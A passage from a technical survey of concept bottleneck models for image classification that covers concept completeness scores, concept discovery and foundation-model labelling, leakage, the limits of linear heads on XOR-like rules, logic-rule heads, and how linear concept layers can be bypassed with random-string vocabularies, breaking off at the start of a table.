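Concept sufficiency is how well the best possible head can predict the label from the concepts. The best-known measure comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, who called it the completeness score. They designed it to explain a network that someone has already trained. A concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, and its score for an image measures how far the activations point that way. Let v(x) be the concept scores, h the network's remaining layers, and r a function that turns concept scores back into activations. Then

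$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(r(v(x)))\big] - a}{A_{\text{network}} - a}$$

The first term in the numerator is the highest accuracy that any r can achieve from the concept scores. A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, so that a is 1%. If the network's accuracy is 81% and the best r achieves 61%, the score is 60/80, or 0.75.

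The score depends on the reference network's accuracy. If the network had reached only 71%, the same 61% would give 60/70, or 0.86, even though the concepts were no better. The formula also compares overall accuracies rather than individual predictions, so a high score does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's behaviour on each image.

The score also depends on the fitted function r. The definition uses the best possible function, but Yeh and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. If training misses a good function, the score is too low. They kept the later layers h fixed, partly to save computation and partly so that the score would reflect the network under study. To measure how well concepts explain a dataset regardless of any network, they suggest dropping the fixed layers, which leaves an ordinary head trained on concept scores. This version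 is closer to what matters for a CBM. A CBM's own accuracy can underestimate this measure because a better head may exist. For example, distillation gained 3.2 points on ImageNet100 without changing the concept scores.

With one yes-or-no concept and a two-way prediction, no training is needed. The formula in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) amounts to choosing the more common prediction among images with the concept and, separately, the more common prediction among images without it, as in the crow example.

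Yeh and colleagues also show how much a single missing concept can matter. Suppose each of m concepts is independently present or absent with equal chance, and the label depends on whether the number present is odd or even. All m concepts together score 1, but any m − 1 of them score 0, because both labels remain equally likely until the last concept is known. A concept's value therefore depends on which others are in the set, so rating concepts one at a time is not enough to judge a list.

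*CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for CBMs, uses the similar name "output completeness" for a different measure. It ranks concepts by how much the true class's score changes when each is masked, then tracks accuracy as concepts are removed or restored in that order. A model scores well if a few concepts provide most of the evidence, so one whose concepts are jointly sufficient but each contribute a little would score badly.

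### Learning the concepts from a trained network

Lists from experts and language models are fixed before anyone knows whether their concepts predict the label or even appear in the images. For a dataset of skin lesions, language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report". De Santis, Tong and colleagues try the opposite order in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Their Mechanistic CBM, or M-CBM, takes its concepts from a network that can already do the task:

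1. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's embedding into features, and features that rarely or never become active are dropped. On ImageNet, the remaining features still recover 96.6% of the network's accuracy.
2. GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. The prompt forbids class names, and near-identical names are merged.
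3. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, in grids of 25 images.
4. A new concept layer on the frozen backbone learns from these labels, and a sparse linear head then learns to predict the class.

The third and fourth steps are there because a name is only a guess about what a feature detects. Unlike ANYBOTTLE, M-CBM trains a detector for whatever the name describes, so a poor name can reduce accuracy.

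De Santis and colleagues wanted to limit leakage, which is label information in the scores beyond what the named concepts express. A head that combines many concepts can use this information more easily, so they compared models that use the same small number of concepts. For each image and class, a concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes. For example, if the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, four concepts are needed.

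The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5. VLG-CBM uses the object detector Grounding DINO to label concepts that a language model proposed, and DN-CBM uses autoencoder features of CLIP. All the models except DN-CBM share the original network's backbone.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
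| DN-CBM (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.55% | too costly |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

M-CBM's accuracy gap is 3.0 points on birds, 6.6 on skin lesions and 4.0 on ImageNet. Label-free CBM's gap on ImageNet is 14.0 points, compared with 4.2 in its original paper, where each class could use 25 to 35 concepts. The difference between the methods shrinks as the number of concepts increases. M-CBM averages 73.64% accuracy on ImageNet over NCC levels from 5 to 30, and Label-free CBM averages 69.08%.

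The original VLG-CBM checks for a concept only in images of the classes it was assigned to, so a detector trained on these labels can learn the class and ignore the concept. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated this on CUB by replacing the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The original VLG-CBM still matched the end-to-end network at an NCC of about 1.5. They therefore modified it to label every concept across all classes, and accuracy fell.

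De Santis and colleagues ran the random-word test on M-CBM too. Its real concepts beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 upwards. The results at an NCC of 5 are therefore the better evidence that discovered concepts help. Even those results include some leakage because, as the researchers acknowledge, models built on random words are still far more accurate than chance.

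The quality of the names and labels mattered most on ImageNet. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%. InternVL3.5 gave many features similar, generic names, and merging them cut the vocabulary from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. The backbone and its features had not changed, so the loss came from naming the features and labelling images with those names.

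### Concept labels from foundation models

GPT-4.1 is an imperfect annotator. Its labels for CUB attributes matched the crowdworkers' labels 69.5% of the time when it was given images in grids, and 74.0% when it was given them one at a time. Labelling ImageNet images one at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) studied such labels more broadly in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They kept each dataset's own concept list, so that every machine label had a reference label to compare with. Besides CUB, they used CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", and Shapes3d, which has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. The table shows precision, which falls when an annotator reports things that are not there, and recall,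 which falls when it misses things that are:

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are on Shapes3d, the dataset a person would find easiest. The models must have encountered colours and shapes before, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes are too unlike the annotators' training images. The high figures for Grounding DINO on CUB may overstate how well it identifies concepts. If its labels came from VLG-CBM's usual procedure, information about the species would have helped, because all birds of a species share the same reference labels. These annotators are also small, and Debole and colleagues say larger ones might do better.

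CBMs trained on these labels often predicted the class well anyway. Debole and colleagues measured class prediction with F1, which combines precision and recall, and concept prediction with AUC. On Shapes3d, where the task was to detect a red pill, a CBM trained on the true concepts scored 0.99 on both. Label-free CBM scored 0.96 on the class but only 0.31 on the concepts. On CUB, the two models scored 0.69 and 0.68 on the class, but 0.91 and 0.25 on the concepts.

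An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, which makes the exact values hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that a detector tends to score images higher when the concept is absent. A linear head can still use such a detector by giving it a negative weight. The scores then carry enough information for the task, but their names are misleading.

To check for leakage, Debole and colleagues trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label and adding the rest one at a time. Their leakage score, from 0 to 1, reflects how much better the classifier trained on predicted concepts did. On CelebA, where the label was the celebrity's recorded gender, training a CBM on human labels reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, with a score of 0.41 compared with 0.92 for VLG-CBM.

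### The cost of a larger vocabulary

Adding a concept can never lower the best achievable accuracy, because the head can give it zero weight. Adding concepts is therefore an easy way for developers to shrink the accuracy gap. On CUB, Label-free CBM originally used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM used 723 and LaBo used at least 2,000, compared with 112 in Koh and colleagues' model. When Debole and colleagues restricted all three models to those 112 concepts, the models predicted species less well than in their original papers. LaBo's F1 score was only 0.27, although it also lacked the bird-trained backbone that the other two had.

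Some of the additional concepts cannot explain anything about a photograph. The bird lists included "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure of how well a mineral resists scratching. A score for "loud, rasping voice" may still help identify a species, because CLIP has to base it on something in the image. Developers who look only at accuracy therefore have no reason to remove it.

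Discovered concepts at least correspond to something the network responds to, but they may be hard to put into words. Yeh and colleagues warn that if a set of discovered concepts scores highly but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that automatic methods need concepts that language can express and a foundation model with knowledge of the field, which specialised tasks may lack. M-CBM's skin-lesion results partly address these concerns, since it used 73 concepts and had a smaller gap than its rivals, but there were no dermatologist's labels to check the concepts against.

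A model with a large concept vocabulary can still give short explanations. M-CBM has 2,648 concepts on ImageNet, but about five account for most of a class's score, which is few enough to read. The explanation is harder to trust than to read, because any of the 2,648 detectors might appear in the next one, and someone would have to check them all. In the knee model, a radiologist could check the detectors for all ten findings.

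## What a linear classifier on top of concepts cannot compute

A CBM can lose accuracy even if its concepts determine the label and its encoder detects them all correctly. A linear head only adds up the weighted concepts, so it cannot compute some labels that depend on how concepts combine.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest example is exclusive-or (XOR), as in "a dog or a car, but not both". Let a be 1 if a photograph shows a dog and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for a car. A linear head with two classes picks the larger of two weighted sums. Subtracting one from the other leaves a single weighted sum, so the head answers "yes" exactly when w_a·a + w_b·b + t is above zero. To compute XOR, the weights would have to meet four conditions:

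$$\begin{aligned} \text{neither:}\quad & t \le 0 \\ \text{dog only:}\quad & w_a + t > 0 \\ \text{car only:}\quad & w_b + t > 0 \\ \text{both:}\quad & w_a + w_b + t \le 0 \end{aligned}$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives w_a + w_b + 2t > 0. Adding the other two gives w_a + w_b + 2t ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights compute XOR.

A linear head can still get three of the four cases right. If it predicts "yes" whenever a + b − 0.5 is above zero, it is wrong only when both concepts are present. Its accuracy is then 75% if the four cases are equally common, and no linear head can do better. Other weights can put the error in any of the other three cases, so when the frequencies differ, the best linear head misclassifies the rarest case.

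Turan and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment. Each simulated picture held one to four shapes, and each shape was a square or a circle, in orange or blue. The heads received the true form and colour of every shape. Turan and colleagues trained them on 80% of 5,000 samples and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Task | Linear head | Network with 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an orange square or a blue circle | 0.766 | 0.953 |
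| Contains exactly one blue shape | 0.677 | 0.982 |

With a single shape, the upper task has the structure of XOR, because knowing only the colour or only the form does not help. If pictures are equally likely to contain one, two, three or four shapes, and the four kinds of shape are equally likely, then a picture with n shapes has neither an orange square nor a blue circle with probability 1/2ⁿ. This averages 23.4% across pictures, so always answering "yes" would score 0.766, the same as the trained linear head.

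On the counting task, always answering "no" would score 0.594 under the same assumptions, so the linear head did learn something. But it did not learn the best linear rule, which is to answer "yes" when there is at most one blue shape. That rule is wrong only when there are no blue shapes, and would score 0.766.

### "At least three" and "exactly three"

Turan and colleagues also claim that a linear head cannot identify an illness that requires three of five symptoms. If this means at least three, the claim is wrong, because giving each symptom a weight of 1 and subtracting 2.5 produces a positive sum for exactly the patients with three or more symptoms.

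"Exactly three" is a different matter. Take every combination of m symptoms once and average the head's sums over them. Each symptom appears in the same share of these combinations, so the average is

$$s_m = t + m\bar{w}$$

where w̄ is the mean of the five weights. This is a straight line in m, so s₃ lies halfway between s₂ and s₄. A head that detects exactly three symptoms would need s₃ above zero and both neighbours at or below it, which is impossible. The same argument rules out "exactly k of n" for every k except 0 and n. XOR is the case "exactly one of two".

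This limit arises only when the designer puts "none" and "two or more" in the same class, as in the yes-or-no question of whether exactly one shape is blue. A linear head can tell the counts apart if each has its own class. For example, if m shapes are blue, the class "exactly s" can have the score 2sm − s². When m is 1, the classes for zero, one and two shapes score 0, 1 and 0, so the head picks "one".

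### Linear and nonlinear heads on four datasets

Turan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of head on the imperfect scores of real concept encoders. Accuracies are in percent, and the CLEVR-Hans versions here have no misleading shortcut:

| Dataset | Linear head | Nonlinear head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.44 | 98.13 | 2.69 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.12 | 97.83 | 8.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42 | 79.29 | 3.87 |
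| COCOLogic | 58.84 | 70.09 | 11.25 |

On ImageNet, the difference was less than half a point.

CLEVR-Hans classes require particular objects, such as a small cube, and the encoder lists each object's attributes separately, in no fixed order. If one picture shows a small cube and a large sphere, and another shows a large cube and a small sphere, both contain one small object, one large object, one cube and one sphere. A head that adds up attributes therefore gives them the same total, although only the first contains a small cube. Giving each position in the list its own weights does not solve the problem, because the small cube may appear in any position.

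The nonlinear head on these two datasets was a Set Transformer, a network built for unordered lists. Some of its advantage therefore comes from ignoring the order of the objects, which an ordinary nonlinear network would have to learn to do. The difference is larger with seven classes, where the head has more such combinations to distinguish.

CIFAR-100 classes are ordinary categories of animals and objects, with no explicit rules defining them. The gain of 3.87 points shows that a weighted sum misses useful information in the concept scores, but it doesn't show which combinations of scores matter. The gain need not come from logical combinations of concepts, since CLIP-based scores are graded and a nonlinear head can also exploit their exact values.

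### The rules of COCOLogic

COCOLogic has the largest difference, and its rules are public. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced the dataset, whose ten classes are listed below. The last column uses the reasoning above to show whether a single weighted sum could separate the class from all other images, given perfect knowledge of which objects are present.

| Class | Rule | Images | Linear? |
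|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 | yes |
| Empty Seat | couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 | yes |
| Leash vs Licence | dog XOR car | 4,188 | no |
| Odd Ride Out | exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus | 3,570 | no |
| Rural Animal Scene | cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 | yes |
| Personal Transport | person, and bicycle XOR car | 279 | no |
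| Breakfast Guests | bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 | yes |
| Pair of Pets | exactly two of cat, dog, bird | 56 | no |
| Ambiguous Pairs | cat XOR dog, and bicycle XOR motorcycle | 36 | no |
| Animal Meets Traffic | horse, cow or sheep, and car, bus or traffic light | 24 | no |

A linear head can compute "and" or "or" alone, but not always when they are combined, as in Animal Meets Traffic. Pictures of a horse with a car or a cow with a bus satisfy this rule, but pictures of a horse with a cow or a car with a bus do not. Both pairs of pictures contain the same four objects, so the linear head's scores for each pair add up to the same total. It therefore cannot put both pictures in the first pair above the threshold and both in the second pair below it.

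A single weighted sum cannot compute six of the ten rules, and those six cover a third of the images. That fits the 11-point difference, but two things complicate the comparison. First, the dataset keeps only images that satisfy exactly one rule. A photograph with a car, no dog and no other vehicle satisfies both Leash vs Licence and Odd Ride Out, so it is excluded, and the head never has to classify the most common kind of image that meets the XOR rule. Second, another of Turan and colleagues' tables suggests that the COCOLogic scores are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight. If so, the 24 images of Animal Meets Traffic count as much as the 8,252 of Occupied Interior.

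Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *COCOLogic-V2*, point out another shortcut in the original: a bowl alone is enough to predict Breakfast Guests. Their new version asks about each of ten rules separately. It also reports accuracy on near-boundary images, which narrowly fail a rule, for example by showing both a dog and a car. Some of their models received the true object labels, which separates the head's errors from the encoder's:

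| Concept scores | Head | Balanced accuracy | Near-boundary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | linear | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| True labels | neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, an object detector | linear | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, an object detector | neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| CLIP | linear | 84.7% | 28.1% |
| CLIP | neural network | 86.5% | 27.1% |

The linear head with true labels is 94.0% accurate but still misclassifies most near-boundary images. The rule "dog or car, but not both" shows how this can happen. Among the test photographs counted for this rule, 674 satisfy it, 4,307 show neither object and only 19 show both. A linear head that computes "dog or car" without the exception is wrong on those 19 and right on 99.6% of the photographs. A head can therefore learn a different rule and still have high accuracy on a natural mix of images.

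A stronger head helps far less when the concept scores are noisy. It adds 50 points of near-boundary accuracy with true labels, 6.5 with scores from the detector and none with those from CLIP. It also needs enough training data. With only 24 images per rule, the neural network reached 62.8% balanced accuracy on true labels, compared with 58.0% for the linear head.

### Compound concepts

Turan and colleagues grant that any task becomes linear with the right concepts. For the dog-or-car rule, adding a concept c for "both a dog and a car" is enough, because a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. In general, a separate concept for each combination of yes-or-no concepts makes every possible label linear. That takes 32 compound concepts for five symptoms, but about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird concepts.

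Even a few compound concepts have drawbacks. They are harder to detect, partly because examples can be scarce, as with the 19 photographs of a dog and a car. They are harder to read, since "orange square and no blue circle" is already a small rule. They are also hard to reuse. For example, "exactly one blue shape" solves the counting task but is useless for the other task. Compound concepts also move the calculation from the head into the encoder, where a person can no longer inspect it. In the extreme case, the compound concept is the class itself, so the head's explanation is empty.

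Some richer concepts involve a smaller tradeoff. In Turan and colleagues' other example of a nonlinear relationship, crop yield is the product of rain and fertility, which becomes a sum if the concepts are logarithms. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* keeps a linear head on COCOLogic but also scores concepts on crops of individual objects, then combines the scores, for instance by adding them. This raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.84%, close to the 70.09% of the nonlinear head on whole-image scores. Allowing more active concepts per image raised it only to 60.01%. Accuracy was highest with three crops per image and fell to 65.40% with ten, because the extra crops added faulty and redundant detections. When the scores are added together, the reader can no longer tell which object a concept belongs to.

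### What a reader loses with a nonlinear head

With a linear head, raising the "red feathers" score by 0.1 changes the total score for "cardinal" by the same amount in every photograph. A reader can therefore use the table of weights to understand how the head will score new photographs.

Under XOR, a dog's contribution depends on whether there is a car. Adding a dog changes the answer from "no" to "yes" if there is no car, and from "yes" to "no" if there is one. If the four combinations of dog and car are equally common, a dog looks irrelevant when rated on its own, as in Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example.

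A nonlinear head also makes the effect of a correction harder to predict. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no car, but the encoder detects a car and no dog. The head outputs "yes", which is correct. If a user corrects only the dog score, the input to the head indicates both objects and it outputs "no", so fixing one error makes the prediction wrong. This can also happen with a linear head, but there a user can tell from the weights in advance what each correction will do.

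Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, describe the loss as one of global interpretability. When the head is a neural network, a user can still change the concepts for one image and see the result, but cannot establish how the model behaves on every possible image.

### Nonlinear heads that people can read

According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), most interpretable concept models use linear heads, and neural additive models are among the few exceptions. Neural additive models pass each concept score through its own small network and add up the results, so a reader can plot each concept's contribution as a curve. This helps with graded scores, but not with XOR on yes-or-no concepts. Each of those concepts has only two possible values, so a weight and a constant can reproduce its contribution, and the four conditions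 contradict each other as before.

Logic rules can express XOR. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, writes a new rule for every image and class. It represents each concept by a truth degree cᵢ between 0 and 1 and also by an embedding, a longer vector with no readable meaning. The prediction takes three steps:

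1. A small network reads each concept's embedding and decides whether the concept should be present or absent. The term ℓᵢ is cᵢ if it should be present and 1 − cᵢ if it should be absent.
2. Another network gives the concept a relevance rᵢ, from 0 to 1.
3. The model joins the relevant terms with "and", which in this version of fuzzy logic means taking the minimum:

$$\hat{y} = \min_i \max(1 - r_i,\ \ell_i)$$

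For a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", with softness irrelevant. If the truth degrees are 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for round and 0.7 for soft, the terms are 0.9 for yellow, 0.8 for not round and 1 for softness, because the rule ignores it. The result is the minimum of these, 0.8.

A single "and" cannot express XOR either, but DCR can use different rules for different images, such as "dog and not car" for one and "car and not dog" for another. Barbiero and colleagues found that DCR recovered the correct XOR rules. It also learned to add two handwritten digits with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems that were given the rules of addition. The drawback is that DCR produces rules for only one image at a time. Joining all the rules from the training data with "or" gives only an approximate overview of the model.

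DCR has done poorly with large vocabularies. With 10,000 concepts, Turan and colleagues obtained 51.76% on CIFAR-100 and 38.61% on COCOLogic, and on ImageNet a single pass through the training data took more than three days. The accuracies are weak evidence about logic rules themselves, because the image backbone in this DCR had to be trained from scratch, while the CBMs in the earlier table used pretrained CLIP.

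Debot and colleagues' Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) replaces the separate rule for each image with a fixed rulebook. Each learned rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. A neural network selects a rule based on the image, and the model then evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts. Because the rulebook is finite, software can prove statements about it before anyone uses the model. On CelebA, for example, Debot and colleagues verified that their model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of check for a model that also uses rules to predict some concepts from others.

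The comparison below forces every concept to be plainly present or absent. The numbers are accuracies in percent, and the middle column repeats the digit task without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1:

| Head | Digit sums | Digit sums, concepts missing | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.02 |
| Neural network | 97.41 | 72.51 | 50.29 |
| Decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 | 49.60 |
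| CMR | 97.25 | 94.65 | 63.17 |
| No concept layer | 83.26 | 83.26 | 65.33 |

The linear head's score of zero results partly from the set-up. Debot and colleagues treat each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question and count an image as correct only if every answer is right. A linear head that picks the class with the highest score could add digits perfectly, using the same formula that separates counts of blue shapes.

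CMR's lead on CelebA, by contrast, comes from its selector, which sees the image itself. A linear head, a tree and a neural network all reach about 50% from the same concepts, so the form of the head hardly matters there, while CMR gains another 13 points. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector needs only three rules to produce any prediction, whatever the concepts are: one that always holds, one that requires every concept, and one that forbids every concept. They present this as a strength because it frees CMR from the limits of its concept list, and they add a training term that favours rules resembling the image's actual concepts. But their proof also means that readable rules do not guarantee that the accuracy comes from the concepts.

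More recent work varies the form of the rules. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) let the head use several formulas instead of one. These can be weighted sums, or expressions that a search procedure builds from operators the user has chosen. Steinmann and colleagues tested a method that searches for a short program to express each COCOLogic-V2 rule. Given true labels and 24 images per rule, it reached 89.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 62.8% for a neural network head. Its accuracy fell to 72.3% when a vision-language model had to detect the objects. *CLMN* (2025), which applies fuzzy rules to text, predicts that a classifier using only those rules would perform poorly because it ignores the underlying feature vectors.

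Decision trees can also compute XOR, by testing for the dog and then for the car. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree that makes at most eight yes-or-no tests of a bird's concepts. On CUB, it matches the accuracy of a CBM whose neural network head has 60,000 parameters and receives graded scores. But the tree gives a sufficient explanation for only 57% of the data. It can pass the remaining birds to a black box that works directly from the image, so some of the accuracy comes from predictions the tree does not explain.

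## When a linear concept layer constrains nothing

A CBM can also have a small accuracy gap because its concept layer restricts nothing. This risk is greatest in a very common recent design, which puts a linear concept encoder on a frozen backbone and a linear head on the encoder. With enough concepts, the head can undo the concept layer and use the embedding just as a linear probe would, whatever the concepts are called.

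### Two matrices that multiply into one

Let z be an embedding of d numbers. A linear concept encoder is a matrix W_c with one row per concept, and a linear head is a matrix W_f with one row per class. The class sums are

$$s = W_f\,(W_c\, z) = (W_f W_c)\, z$$

The product W_f W_c has one row per class and one column per embedding number, like a linear probe. Every CBM of this kind is therefore a linear probe, and with enough concepts the converse also holds. Take any probe with matrix W. If W_c has d linearly independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then the head can use the weights

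$$W_f = W\,(W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top$$

Multiplying this by W_c gives back W exactly, so the CBM makes the same prediction as the probe on every image. W_c can have d independent rows only if there are at least d concepts, but the result doesn't depend on what those concepts are named.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a probe scores "crow" as 3z₁ + z₂. The concept layer has two concepts named after random strings, "yeoxs" = z₁ + z₂ and "gsankm" = z₁ − z₂. A head that computes 2 × yeoxs + gsankm gets 3z₁ + z₂, the same as the probe. Adding a third concept, "qkfns" = z₁, cannot change which scores are possible, but the head can now get the same score from yeoxs + 2 × qkfns, which gives a different explanation for identical predictions.

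A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers. If the directions for 2,500 random strings are as independent as possible, they span all 2,048 dimensions, so the layer's head can match any probe. Directions trained on a vision-language model's scores may be less independent. Each score is the product of a text vector and an image vector, so if those vectors have 1,024 numbers, a least-squares fit to the scores has at most 1,024 independent directions, however many strings there are. But the head only has to match one good probe. With 100 classes, only the differences between class sums affect the prediction, so 99 directions are enough if they span the differences between that probe's class weights.

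Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer concepts than dimensions. They drew the entries of W_c at random from a normal distribution and considered a probe with one output, w·z + b. If the head is the best possible linear one, its expected squared error in reproducing that output satisfies

$$E(K) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & K < d \\ 0 & K \ge d \end{cases}$$

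Here K is the number of concepts and λ_max is the variance of the embedding in its most variable direction. The factor is 1 − K/d because K random directions capture, on average, a fraction K/d of the squared length of w. For a 2,048-dimensional embedding, the factor is 75% with 512 random concepts, 50% with 1,024 and 10% with 1,843.

Accuracy usually falls less than these figures suggest. The bound assumes that embeddings vary as much in every direction as in the most variable one, but real embeddings vary mostly in a small share of their directions. Errors in the class sums also don't reduce accuracy as long as the right class still has the highest sum.

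### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 backbone. One vocabulary was 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters. Another came from the nouns, verbs and adjectives on Wikipedia's Roman law page, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate". Linear CBMs with either vocabulary exceeded 85% accuracy. A linear CBM's accuracy barely changed when random strings replaced GPT-3's concepts for the actual classes.

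Such a model still produces an explanation for each image, listing "hboxpfschan" or "jurisprudentes" among the five concepts that contributed most. A reader can tell something is wrong only because the words are absurd. If someone gave the same five concepts names like "striped tail" and "pointed ears", the explanation would look convincing and the model's accuracy would not change.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test that keeps sensible concepts but shuffles their scores among the training images, so that a photograph of a crow might get the scores of a sofa. Oikarinen and colleagues' Label-free CBM, which has a linear encoder and a linear head, stayed almost as accurate as with the correct scores. The experimenters had to switch off its filter for poorly matched neurons, which would otherwise have removed every concept. The filter would probably be less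 effective against random strings, because CLIP scores a string consistently and a linear layer can learn to match those scores.

In the same test, a CBM that passes only yes-or-no concept values to its head performed at or near chance. With shuffled labels, the best guess for each concept is its more common value, which is the same for every image. Rounding to yes or no then erases the small differences between images that a linear head could have used.

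Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to detect an unsuitable vocabulary before training. They take an image's 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 are equal. With SAIL as the scorer on ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. Their results with CLIP do not support their claim that this separation is consistent across models. On ImageNet100, the average with CLIP was 4.479 for the relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law. On CUB, it was lower for Roman law than for the annotated bird attributes.

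### What a nonlinear encoder changes

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues make the concept encoder nonlinear by putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers. The choice of concepts then mattered much more. On ImageNet100, the nonlinear CBM with a distilled head reached 85.47% accuracy with relevant concepts and roughly 25 points less with random strings. Its accuracy with random strings also varied more between training runs. But even with these meaningless concepts, the model classified more than half of the images correctly, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

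The nonlinearity also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts. Without distillation, the linear CBM reached 87.96% and the nonlinear one 82.27%. That 5.69-point difference is well over half of the nonlinear CBM's 9.03-point gap to the linear probe. Both CBMs used the same vocabulary, so this part of the gap is not evidence of missing concepts.

According to Tapli and colleagues, the ReLU prevents the model from bypassing its concepts through matrix multiplication. It does so only in part. With the nonlinear encoder, the class sums are

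$$s = W_f W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z) = (W_f W_2)\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)$$

The head still merges with the encoder's last layer, W₂, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the hidden layer. With enough independent concepts, the head can reproduce any such classifier. But training has already shaped the hidden layer to predict the concept scores before the head learns anything. If the vocabulary is "dog", "fur" and "wheels", the hidden layer has to keep features that separate them. If the vocabulary is random strings, the hidden layer is presumably less likely to keep those features.

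A better encoder could make random strings more useful. If it predicted SAIL's similarity scores perfectly, its output would be a linear function of SAIL's image vector. With enough independent strings, the head could then recover a linear probe on that vector, regardless of the names. The 25-point drop therefore reflects information that this encoder loses in predicting the scores, not a requirement that concepts be meaningful. The nonlinear encoder does not fix the underlying problem, but it is useful for comparing vocabularies because the linear encoder hides the difference between them.

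Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a related point about nonlinear functions that can be reversed. Post-hoc CBMs add a concept layer to a backbone that someone has already trained. Suppose the embeddings occupy a flat m-dimensional part of the d-dimensional space, and the concept layer multiplies an embedding a by a random matrix P and applies a reversible function σ, such as tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. With at least m concepts, the embedding can be rebuilt exactly from the scores c:

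$$a = U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

The columns of U are m directions spanning the occupied part of the space, and † is the same kind of inverse that undid W_c above. A flexible enough head can reverse the squeezing, solve for the m coordinates, rebuild the embedding and apply the original classifier. Since m may be much smaller than d, far fewer than 2,048 concepts could be enough. Real embeddings are unlikely to lie on a perfectly flat surface, but random projections approximately preserve distances on curved surfaces, by a related theorem.

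As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random directions to the concept layer in experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the backbone with no bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs built on established concept sources did only marginally better than those built on the same number of random directions.

### When the concept detectors are wrong

Because accuracy reveals so little about the concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues examined the layer directly. They used Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so that the true concepts are known. The task was to identify a single object among 36 classes. They compared the usual trained head with an oracle head, which applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes and cannot adapt to faulty scores. Figures are accuracies in percent:

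| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Trained head | Oracle head |
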